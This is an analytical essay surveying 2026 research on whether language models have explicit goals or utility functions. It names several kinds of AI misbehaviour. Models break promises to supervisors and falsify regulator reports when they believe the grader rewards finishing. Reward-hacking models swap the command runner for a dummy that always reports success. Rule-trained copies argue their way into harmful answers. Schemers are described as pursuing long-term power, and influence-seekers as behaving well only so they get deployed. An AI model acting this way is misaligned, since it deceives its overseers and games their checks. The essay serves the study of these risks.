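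Another commenter asked how people behave in similar situations. If people who care about pandas also wrote no better when it would help pandas, the result would be weak evidence about whether models have desires. The reply was that a human comparison would be valuable but was outside the project's scope and budget, and that the main point stands without it. This is right for safety, where what matters is whether the preferences change the model's behaviour. But Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that these preferences do not motivate models the way equivalent ones might motivate living creatures, and that comparison needs data from people.

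The experiments did not include the latest frontier models because of the cost, and motivating preferences might appear in other settings. The one clearly positive result for a large utility gap came entirely from the policy outcomes. It seemed to arise because models did worse work for policies they disliked, rather than better work for policies they liked.

### Reports of motivation that match choices

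A third commenter pointed to apparently contrary evidence. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion. They gave similar ratings when asked again.

The ratings also matched behaviour. When a model had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, the task it consistently picked had a rating 12 points higher on average, even though the ratings came from separate sessions. Ratings correlated with the judged quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41, depending on how Nahum and colleagues asked the question) and with judged effort (0.31 to 0.44).

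These correlations compare different tasks, so the task could explain both the rating and the result. A model asked to count to a billion will do badly regardless of effort. The reply to the commenter made a similar point, that a model's report of how much it likes a task may partly predict how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the stakes.

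Nahum and colleagues also ran experiments in which they kept the task the same but told a model that success would earn it $1,000, or that its effort would make no difference. The promise of money made the model more likely to choose the task, and the discouraging message made it less likely. Discouragement also reliably lowered the quality of its work, while encouragement and rewards had mixed effects on quality.

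The two studies are therefore more compatible than they look. Stated consequences can affect which option a model selects, but little evidence suggests that attractive consequences make it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar result from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

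In other experiments, models can do more than answer questions and write. *new experimental paper on llm welfare* reports that Valen Tagliabue and a co-author compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment with varying costs and rewards. They found "a notable degree of mutual support" between the two. *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. These results make it implausible that models' stated preferences never affect what they do. They do not favour a single ranking of outcomes, however, because we would expect the same results if contextual values influenced only some decisions.

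### A map inside the agent

To learn whether an agent acts on predictions about its world, researchers have to find what it represents, because its choices and effort are only outward signs. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a gridworld described in text. At each step, the model received the whole grid, reasoned in words, and moved one square towards a goal square named in its instructions.

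The researchers took the model's activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and trained a small network to predict what each square of the grid contained. The resulting map of the grid, as the model represents it, was correct for roughly 70 to 76 percent of squares. It showed few of the walls accurately but placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. A linear probe did much worse, at 39.1 percent on one grid size, so the information was not in a simple form.

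On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded from the model. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

The evidence for this is suggestive but weaker than the percentages make it seem. Two of the four moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 percent of moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to turning a blurred estimate into a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves, but a move is also more likely to fit at least one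 of ten candidates by chance.

They also found some sign of a plan. A second decoder, using activations from before the model began reasoning, predicted the first five moves exactly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. This bears on PREDICTIVE because the model represents something about moves it has not yet made. It does not show that the model compares the results of different plans.

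The experiment provides less evidence about CAUSAL. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. Editing single layers at the positions they had used to decode the map had no effect. As with the maze network, even a successful edit would have changed where the model took the goal to be, not what it valued.

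The model's goal came from its instructions, but other things also influenced its moves. In some grids, the researchers left a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. That would be the kind of contextual value shard theory describes, and it counts against GENERAL even in a task this simple.

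### When actions do not fit beliefs

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model in a grid where the agent needs a key to get through a door. An agent can fail because it is wrong about where it is, values the wrong squares, or does not act on its beliefs and values. The paper tries to measure the third kind of failure.

They used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each possible state of the grid was. They estimated the value of each state from the model's own moves, assuming that it usually moves to a state it values more. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model makes, both calculated from the model's estimated beliefs.

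For example, suppose the probes give an 80 percent chance that the agent is in one square and a 20 percent chance it is in another. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 from either square, so its expected value is 1. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.6. If it moves right, there is no gap, even if it turns out to be in the second square.

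Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Yet the probe's accuracy at decoding the model's location fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model choose a move without giving it a clearer representation of the grid.

The weak point of this measurement is the values, which predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, when guessing would get 25 percent. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so part of the change in the gap may reflect differences in the fitted values. More fundamentally, values inferred from moves are an as-if utility, so a gap could mean that the model failed to act on its values or that it never had the values the method assigned to it.

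The clearest cases do not depend on those estimates. Okcu and colleagues describe three where the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. In 682 cases where the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning, the accuracy of its answers about the grid changed only 14 times. These findings are hard to reconcile with an agent that ranks the predicted outcomes of its moves and picks the best.

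Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decision by inserting a sentence and by editing its activations. When the sentence said that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it was still fairly undecided, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if it was at least 95 percent set on another move. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6 percent of cases. Editing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a certain move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with those from another decision redirected the model in 20.8 percent of cases.

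The text this model writes therefore partly determines its actions, and a researcher can read and change that text. But the inserted sentence recommended a move without changing which outcomes count as good, so it is not the edit that CAUSAL requires. The activation results show that these particular edits did not control the model's choices, but the model could still have an internal ranking of outcomes.

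### A signal of how things are going

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found something inside language models that does behave like an evaluation. They used reinforcement learning to train several models to move through mazes made of emoji, where one emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. They chose emoji without emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index, so that any link with good or bad would have to come from the training.

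Researchers recorded the models' activations on rewarded and punished paths through mazes and extracted a direction for each. The two directions were nearly opposite. They then added each direction to a model's activations during tasks unrelated to mazes, a technique called *steering*. The punishment direction made models describe themselves negatively, refuse requests, express uncertainty and keep going back over their work. The reward direction had the opposite effects.

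The axis also had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, so reinforcement learning apparently attached the maze's rewards and punishments to a representation the models already had. Han and colleagues say the axis represents *functional welfare*, meaning whether things are going well or badly for the model, given its goals. They don't claim that the models experience anything.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction without training a model on rewards. They wrote conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets feedback after each attempt on whether it succeeded. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations just after and just before it satisfies a rule it has worked out.

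Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, moved down this axis just before writing something like "Wait" and changing its approach to a mathematics problem. Steering the model up the axis made it carry on with its current approach, and steering it down made it backtrack more. The axis influences behaviour, but that alone does not make it a utility function.

### Utility, progress estimate or mood

A utility function assigns value to possible outcomes, including ones the agent is only considering. A progress estimate gives the chance that the agent's present course will succeed. A mood here means a general signal that spreads from one activity to unrelated ones. The three can rise and fall together, but changing each should have a different effect. Reversing the lamp agent's utility function would make it try to keep the lamp dark. Lowering its progress estimate would make it look for another way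 to light the lamp. Lowering its mood might also make it less confident in its other work.

The steering results mostly fit a progress estimate. More persistence, less backtracking and greater confidence are what we would expect from an agent that thinks it is succeeding, and none of them involves pursuing a different goal. The same axis is active in mazes, mathematics and code, so we can't tell from its level which goal the model is making progress towards. Like the chess program's score for rooks, a progress estimate changes with the agent's beliefs even if its goal stays the same, so the axis fails INDEPENDENT.

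Researchers disagree somewhat about what the axis estimates. Jiang and colleagues interpret theirs as the model's confidence in its current course. Han and colleagues found that values along their axis were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones even when the model was equally confident in both, and they conclude that the axis tracks more than confidence.

The signal also behaves somewhat like a mood, in that its effects spill over into unrelated tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", to other words. They then asked each copy to use its preferred word in variable names while solving programming problems. The copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, just as the original model did when steered upwards. Using a favourite word in a variable name doesn't make a program more likely to be correct, so it should not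 have affected an accurate estimate of progress. Refusals of unrelated requests after steering towards punishment look like a similar spillover.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues bears on whether the value axis ranks options. They asked the original model to pick one item from a list while they steered its activations for a single item. Moving that item up the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. They also tried a second direction, the "boundary" axis, found by comparing the model's activations on a paragraph written after it first received approval with those on the paragraph that earned that approval. Moving an item up this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent.

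The boundary axis is thus a better candidate for part of an evaluator. It passes a small version of CAUSAL, since editing how good an option seemed made the model choose it more often. But the effect is modest, the options were words in a list rather than predicted states of the world, and nobody has shown that the same axis governs the model's choices elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that it represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval. They built it from a game in which approval was the only sign of success, so the experiment can't show whether the model would still favour a good option that nobody would approve of.

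## Do language models come to pursue what the grader rewards

A model that pursues good work and one that pursues its grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader approves only of good work. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, such as a set of tests or a second model that scores answers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published an experiment designed to distinguish the two motives. The experiment builds on an earlier account of which motives training should favour.

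### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025. On this view, a language model's decisions are determined jointly by many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that make certain actions more likely. Training strengthens a pattern if those actions bring reward. Predicting which patterns will influence the trained model's decisions therefore requires estimating how much each pattern would cause its own selection.

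For a coding agent, the main causes and effects form a chain:

actions → tests passed and a good score from a reward model → reward → influence over the deployed model → long-term effects, such as power or money

The graph also has a side branch from the tests and the score to a log file, where the developers keep a copy of the reward. A model's motive can target any point on the graph, and the target's position helps predict whether training will select that motive. For example, a motive to get a high number in the log file will gain influence if it leads the model to pass tests. It will gain none if it leads the model to edit the file, because training does not use the file.

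Three kinds of motive can earn as much reward as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, selection itself, or something else close to selection on the graph.
- *Schemers* want something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and seek selection as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, with weights that happen to produce the most reward.

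If the agent is competent, all three motives lead to the same behaviour in training. The motive the developers intended may earn less reward. A model that only wants to write correct code loses reward whenever a test is wrong, while a model with any of the other three motives writes code that passes the test.

A patchwork of proxies is close to what shard theory predicts. Some proxies matter only when their object is present. For example, a desire to pass faulty tests has no effect on tasks without such tests. Other proxies are active only in certain contexts, such as coding but not conversation. The main reason to doubt that a patchwork will last, given in *Physics of RL*, is that reasoning about reward carries over to new kinds of task, while a proxy may not. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one proxy for each would be enough.

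### Several ways to seek selection

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. Training never requires the model to stop seeking selection, so the model may lose that condition, or never acquire it, and end up seeking selection for its own sake. A reason to expect schemers instead is that there are many more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward. But counting possibilities is weak evidence about what training produces, as with contextual utility functions.

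Fitness-seekers can also differ from one another. One might want the total reward for the present *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the *return* on its present action,

Gₜ = rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. If a single reward arrives at the end and there is no discount, every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically. If rewards arrive along the way, the second agent ignores those it has already received. A third kind, the *influence-seeker*, wants to keep its influence over the model's behaviour, and will give up reward now if that helps it survive.

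Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish some of these. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training process in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

| Motive | In training | In an honest test that the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on this episode | Does what earns reward | Takes the maximum reward |
| Influence after deployment | The same | Behaves well, so that developers deploy it |
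| Long-term power | The same | Probably behaves well, for the same reason |
| Patchwork of proxies | The same | Depends on which proxies the test activates |

A reward-seeker that distrusts the offer may also behave well. Redwood Research warns that developers who train against failures on such tests may get a model that no longer believes them, or one that wants influence instead of reward.

The behavioral selection model defines a motive as a pattern that favours actions it "believes" will lead to something. Even a tendency to close every open bracket counts. The definition is a tool for predicting behaviour, and it leaves open whether the network contains separate beliefs and goals, or whether any of these motives is an explicit utility function. To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, researchers have to change the belief.

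### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Suppose someone convinces the agents in the lamp room that the grader now rewards a dark lamp. The lamp agent would still try to light it, and the habit agent would still pull the lever. An agent that wanted reward would keep the lamp dark. An agent that wanted to please its designers might do the same, if it assumed that the grader rewards what they want. To distinguish the last two agents, the experimenter must also convince the agent being tested that its designers still want the lamp lit.

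Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to another goal.

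They changed the models' beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. About 4,600 documents described what each party preferred or rewarded but never showed an AI responding to those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

The researchers could have put the same claims in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 read in a prompt that the grader and the users disagreed, it sometimes reasoned that this was a test and sided with the users.

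The experiment set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership (standing for the developer), and European Union law, which served as a control because it has little to do with everyday coding. They disagreed about three matters of style in the Python programming language:

- whether to build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or in a loop;
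- whether to use double or single quotation marks;
- whether to catch errors or let the program stop.

None of these choices makes a program more correct. For each feature f and each pair of parties, the researchers finetuned two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers its opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

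where R is the share of a copy's solutions that have the feature. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

A feature that already appears 95 percent of the time has little room to rise, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with log(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.4, and a rise from 89 to 99 percent counts as 2.5.

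An earlier version of the experiment, which changed beliefs about only one party, shows why the contrast is necessary. The researchers finetuned a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents stating that EU law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. It kept its aim and used the new fact to work out how to pursue that aim, much as an agent with a separate goal and world model would. But it had been finetuned on examples of this kind of reasoning about leadership's wishes, so its behavior is weak evidence of what ordinary training produces.

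### Checking the measure on models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues first tried the full method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had finetuned one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please in every pairing. In three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had favoured the grader more strongly, so the finetuning did have some of its intended effect.

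A more demanding check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Here is the average gap in the grader's favour against the other three parties, for comprehensions on the short Python problems:

| Model | Before training that rewarded cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
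| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned. If a model had only memorized a way to edit test files, the documents should not change whether it writes a loop or a comprehension. Before seeing these results, Redwood Research had also judged that gpt-oss-120b internalized its training more than Kimi K2.5 did.

### The grader's pull during o3's training

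The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

Averaged over the tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest (estimated probability 1.000 for each). Pairings without the grader changed much less, although the users' advantage over EU law probably grew a little too (0.980).

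The grader's advantage over users clearly rose on the short Python problems, but it probably fell on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma (the probability of a rise was 0.171).

The researchers then replaced the matters of style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one test, the model can finish only by using an editing tool, and to get access to the tool it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

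| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It kept its word much more often once it learned that the grader rewards honesty, and usually did so even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

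In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if the model gives up, and decides to make the promise and break it.

### A goal that reads a belief

The two late copies started from the same weights and differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. If that change in belief affects what a model does, something in the model works like a goal and takes the belief as an input. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not change with the belief.

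Only a belief has changed here, as in the experiment where pressing a lever stopped affecting the rat's food. A complete test would also change the desire, as Adams did using nausea. Nobody has yet made a grader's approval worthless to a language model and checked whether the model stops following the grader.

The closest result, cited by Højmark and colleagues, is in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The edit may have removed a goal of satisfying the grader, or only the information that a grader was present.

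An agent could have a utility function over its world model that values the reward process, because the grader is part of the world. Language models learn about tests, scores and training from text, and they can represent what a grader will reward just as they can represent whether a lamp is lit. Hibbard and others contrasted agents that value reward with agents that value something in their world model, but this agent would fit both descriptions. It would satisfy the formal definition of model-based utility, and it would still tape over the camera if it believed that the grader checked only the camera's image.

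The experiment does not show that o3 has such a utility function. On matters of style, o3 would get the same results if it simply recalled which of the two options the grader prefers and chose that one. It would not need to predict or rank outcomes. In the case of the promise, the model also has to see that finishing the task means breaking its word, but this takes only one step of foresight.

Of the five tests for explicit utility, the results best support INDEPENDENT, because the tendency to follow the grader persists when beliefs about what the grader rewards are reversed. They give some support to GENERAL, because the same tendency appears in choices about both style and honesty. CAUSAL remains open, because the researchers edited the beliefs but not the goal.

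### Compliance or selective memory

The growth in the gap is evidence against the explanation that reinforcement learning made o3 more willing to do what any party wants, since that would give it no reason to favour the grader. A habit of complying with graders in particular would explain the growth. But if that habit depends on the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, it is already reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition. The remaining dispute is whether the habit results from something more elaborate, such as comparing predicted rewards.

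Differences in what the models remembered are a more serious problem. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the invented preferences in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's and almost never anyone else's. A model that remembers only the grader's preference is not choosing the grader over someone else. Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented facts more often.

To check whether better recall explains the trend, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and confused none. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing, so better recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an answer that recalls only the grader's preference passes this filter, so the result doesn't show that the models weighed both parties' wishes. The filter also left little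 data, keeping at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the tasks.

The motive could cause the selective memory. When the researchers asked the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b which style EU law prefers, it answered correctly only 27 percent of the time. When trained on the same EU documents without the opposing ones, the model was always right. When the researchers repeated the questions, the leadership-pleasing version recalled both preferences in 18 percent of its answers but gave leadership's, often after reasoning about what leadership would want it to say. What this model was trained to want affects what it reports as fact. That counts against DISTINCT, although a model may misreport a belief it still holds.

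Some other explanations fit the results poorly. The grader's advantage grew even among answers with reasoning of similar length, and later checkpoints did not find the documents about the grader more believable relative to the others. But the researchers did not test the grader against another authority closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide. The grader's advantage may have grown because a model that thinks more about software as it trains is reminded of graders more easily than of company leaders.

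The trend also depends on how the researchers changed the models' beliefs. When they stated the parties' preferences in the prompt, both the early and the late checkpoint sided with the grader, but the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank. Højmark and colleagues argue that the late checkpoint was more likely to treat such prompts as tests, and its reasoning referred to evaluation more often. It was also worse at following instructions in general. These explanations are plausible, but part of the argument against the prompt method is that it doesn't show the rise the researchers expected. The evidence for a rise therefore comes from one method applied to one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

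### Against Turner's criteria

Turner predicts that standard training will not produce a reward optimizer. These results do not refute that prediction, because in the main tests the model never has to choose between reward and the task. In the style tests, it completes the task whichever party it sides with. When it breaks its promise, it is dishonest but still completes the task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, contains a closer match. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, while stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. This is a single example, and across the study's tests for reward-seeking, which included other kinds of situation, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases,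 below Turner's threshold of 70 percent.

Turner also required attempts to influence the reward signal itself. In some tests, models searched for the grading script or tried to read it in up to a third of runs, but reading a script does not change the reward.

The two definitions cover different sets of models. *Reward is not the optimization target* classifies an agent by its choices, so an agent can count as a reward optimizer without representing reward. Højmark and colleagues require a reward-seeker to represent the grader, but not to prefer reward over the task. The late o3 checkpoint could be a reward-seeker in their sense and still not give up a finished program for a reward button.

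### Cheating without a general drive

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded models for cheating and looked at what else the models learned. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on many coding environments that were easy to cheat in. Unlike some earlier researchers, they did not teach the models beforehand that the cheats existed.

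Both models found ways to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first. The researchers had varied one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but the models still found one that did. They replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

Some of this carried over to new situations. The trained models cheated more often when tested at chess against a strong program. Another environment was meant to test whether a model would take more processors than allowed. There, gpt-oss-120b mainly cheated in a different way, by doing long calculations before the timer started, so it had learned more than a list of actions to repeat.

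But the models did not cheat at every opportunity. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, a model could have searched the files, found the reward function and seen how to exploit it. It usually did not search, but on the few occasions when it did, it exploited the function.

The models also showed almost no wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or cooperation with malicious users, on tests with no obvious reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) had found such misbehaviour in related experiments, though not consistently.

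Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks and a weak drive to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a model could game its reward. The learning they describe is close to what one would expect from a patchwork of contextual influences.

They also caution that the models may have lacked the ability to find some exploits, that a slight penalty for long answers may have discouraged searching, and that nearly all the training tasks involved software. Longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive.

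Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found similarly uneven results when they trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments. The model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of new coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The rate rose only slightly on another such set and on cheating tasks that mostly involved writing text.

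They also trained copies to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations and helping people cause serious harm. These copies still learned to cheat when cheating brought reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and the copies learned to give them. In 92 percent of these answers, the copies argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife is only a small weapon. The model without a constitution did this in 34 percent of its answers. In the o3 experiment, changing a belief changed behaviour, whereas here rewarding behaviour seems to have changed what the models believed about their rules, or at least how they justified breaking them.

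Højmark and colleagues' strong results are compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's inconsistent ones, because the experiments require different things of a model. The invented documents give a model a belief about what the grader rewards, and it only has to act on that belief. In the maze, it had to value the information enough to look for it. An agent that ranked outcomes by their predicted reward would value finding out how its reward is calculated, provided it was capable enough to think of searching. One way to test for such an agent would be to give a model an easy and obvious way to learn what its grader rewards, in tasks unlike those it trained on, and count how often it looks.

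## What follows for designs that rely on model-based utility

Hibbard's argument applies only to agents that choose actions by scoring the states their world model predicts. Scoring the lamp instead of the camera image removes such an agent's reason to tape the camera. If a trained agent has no evaluator that reads its world model, there is no score whose input a designer could change, so a better utility function can't make it safer. The agent may still be harmless, like the habit agent, which never tapes the camera.

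Nobody has yet found a complete evaluator of this kind inside a trained network. A designer who wants the protection Hibbard described has four options: build the parts by hand, find the goal inside a trained network and replace it, train contextual values that refer to the world, or state the goal in words to a language model. The table shows which of the five tests each option is guaranteed to pass regardless of what training produces.

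| Response | DISTINCT | PREDICTIVE | CAUSAL | GENERAL | INDEPENDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the parts | Yes | Yes | If the planner makes the choice | If the planner makes every choice | If the evaluator holds only ends |
| Replace the goal | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, and the edit tests it | If one search governs everything | If the target concept stays stable |
| Contextual values | No | No, but may develop | No | No | No |
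| Goal in words | For the text, not its effect | No | No | No | For the text, not its interpretation |

### Building the parts in

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an architecture with a separate world model and *cost module*. The world model predicts the states that a series of actions would lead to, and the cost module scores them. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module outputs a single number, the agent's predicted discomfort. It has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the *intrinsic cost*, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent or a broken rule, while the *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

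In the slides of LeCun (2022), the agent applies the cost C to every state it predicts. Planning then means choosing the actions that minimize

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T),

where sₜ is the predicted state at step t. This is close to Hibbard's agent with the sign reversed. Engineers know where the evaluator is, it scores predictions, and changing it changes what the planner picks.

GENERAL is less secure. The slides also include an *actor*, a module that maps a state directly to an action. If engineers train the actor on the planner's past choices and let it act alone to save time, the agent acquires habits that the evaluator never checks. In the room with the dead lever, the actor might keep pulling the lever even though the planner would press the new switch.

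Training all the modules together can undo the separation even though the source code still lists them separately. Suppose that the reward depends on the camera and that gradient descent adjusts every module at once to increase it. One day the agent happens to tape the camera and gets rewarded. Training can now make taping more likely in at least three ways:

- The evaluator gives a higher score to an image of a lit lamp.
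- The planner favours the tape whatever its score.
- The world model predicts that tape lights lamps.

After the last change, the unchanged evaluator still scores the variable that engineers labelled "lamp lit", but that variable no longer tracks the lamp. Engineers can guard against this by training the world model only to predict observations, without a reward signal. LeCun's hard-wired cost prevents the first change but not the other two. *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a forum discussion of the proposal, calls the agent "an optimizer by design" but asks whether its trainable modules could develop goals of their own.

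Engineers also have to write a fixed evaluator before the model it takes as input exists. In LeCun's slides, the hard-wired cost takes the state s as its input, and training determines how s represents the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with two models that encode the same belief in opposite orders. According to the forum discussion, specifying the cost module is also an open problem, and naive choices, such as counting human pain as a cost, could lead to catastrophe. If engineers mistakenly match the cost to the image instead of the lamp, an agent with the same architecture tapes the camera instead of pressing the switch.

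### Desires that attach to a learned model

Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain solves the matching problem by learning. In his account, a person builds a world model from scratch, and rewards gradually attach desires to the concepts in it. An AI built this way would fall between Hibbard's agent and a network trained end to end. Its engineers would write the world model, the value function and the planner as separate parts, but training would determine what the agent values.

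*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains the process with an imaginary agent that starts with no desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon compares how much the agent desires a situation with the reward that arrives. If the agent gave a situation 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon does not understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. Together, the agent and the demon learn to get reward, but the agent itself pursues whatever the demon has made desirable.

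An agent can come to want reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, a desire for nothing else. He expects the weak kind at most, partly because of what he calls "finders keepers". Someone who learns as a child that candy predicts reward may later learn that certain brain signals predict it too. This later discovery does not create a desire for the signals, because the person already expected the reward and so there is no prediction error to learn from.

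The same reasoning works in the lamp room as long as the agent never tapes the camera. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the camera shows a lit lamp, and the agent already expects a reward of 1 from a lit lamp. When it notices that the image predicts reward equally well, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the image does not become desirable. But if the agent ever tapes the camera, the lamp is dark, so it expects 0 and receives 1. This error of 1 makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable, and that could be the lamp image or the tape.

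An agent that foresaw this could refuse to try the tape. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration" and compares it to never smoking for fear of addiction. The strategy protects bad desires as well as good ones. An agent that already valued the image could avoid any experience that would teach it to care about the lamp.

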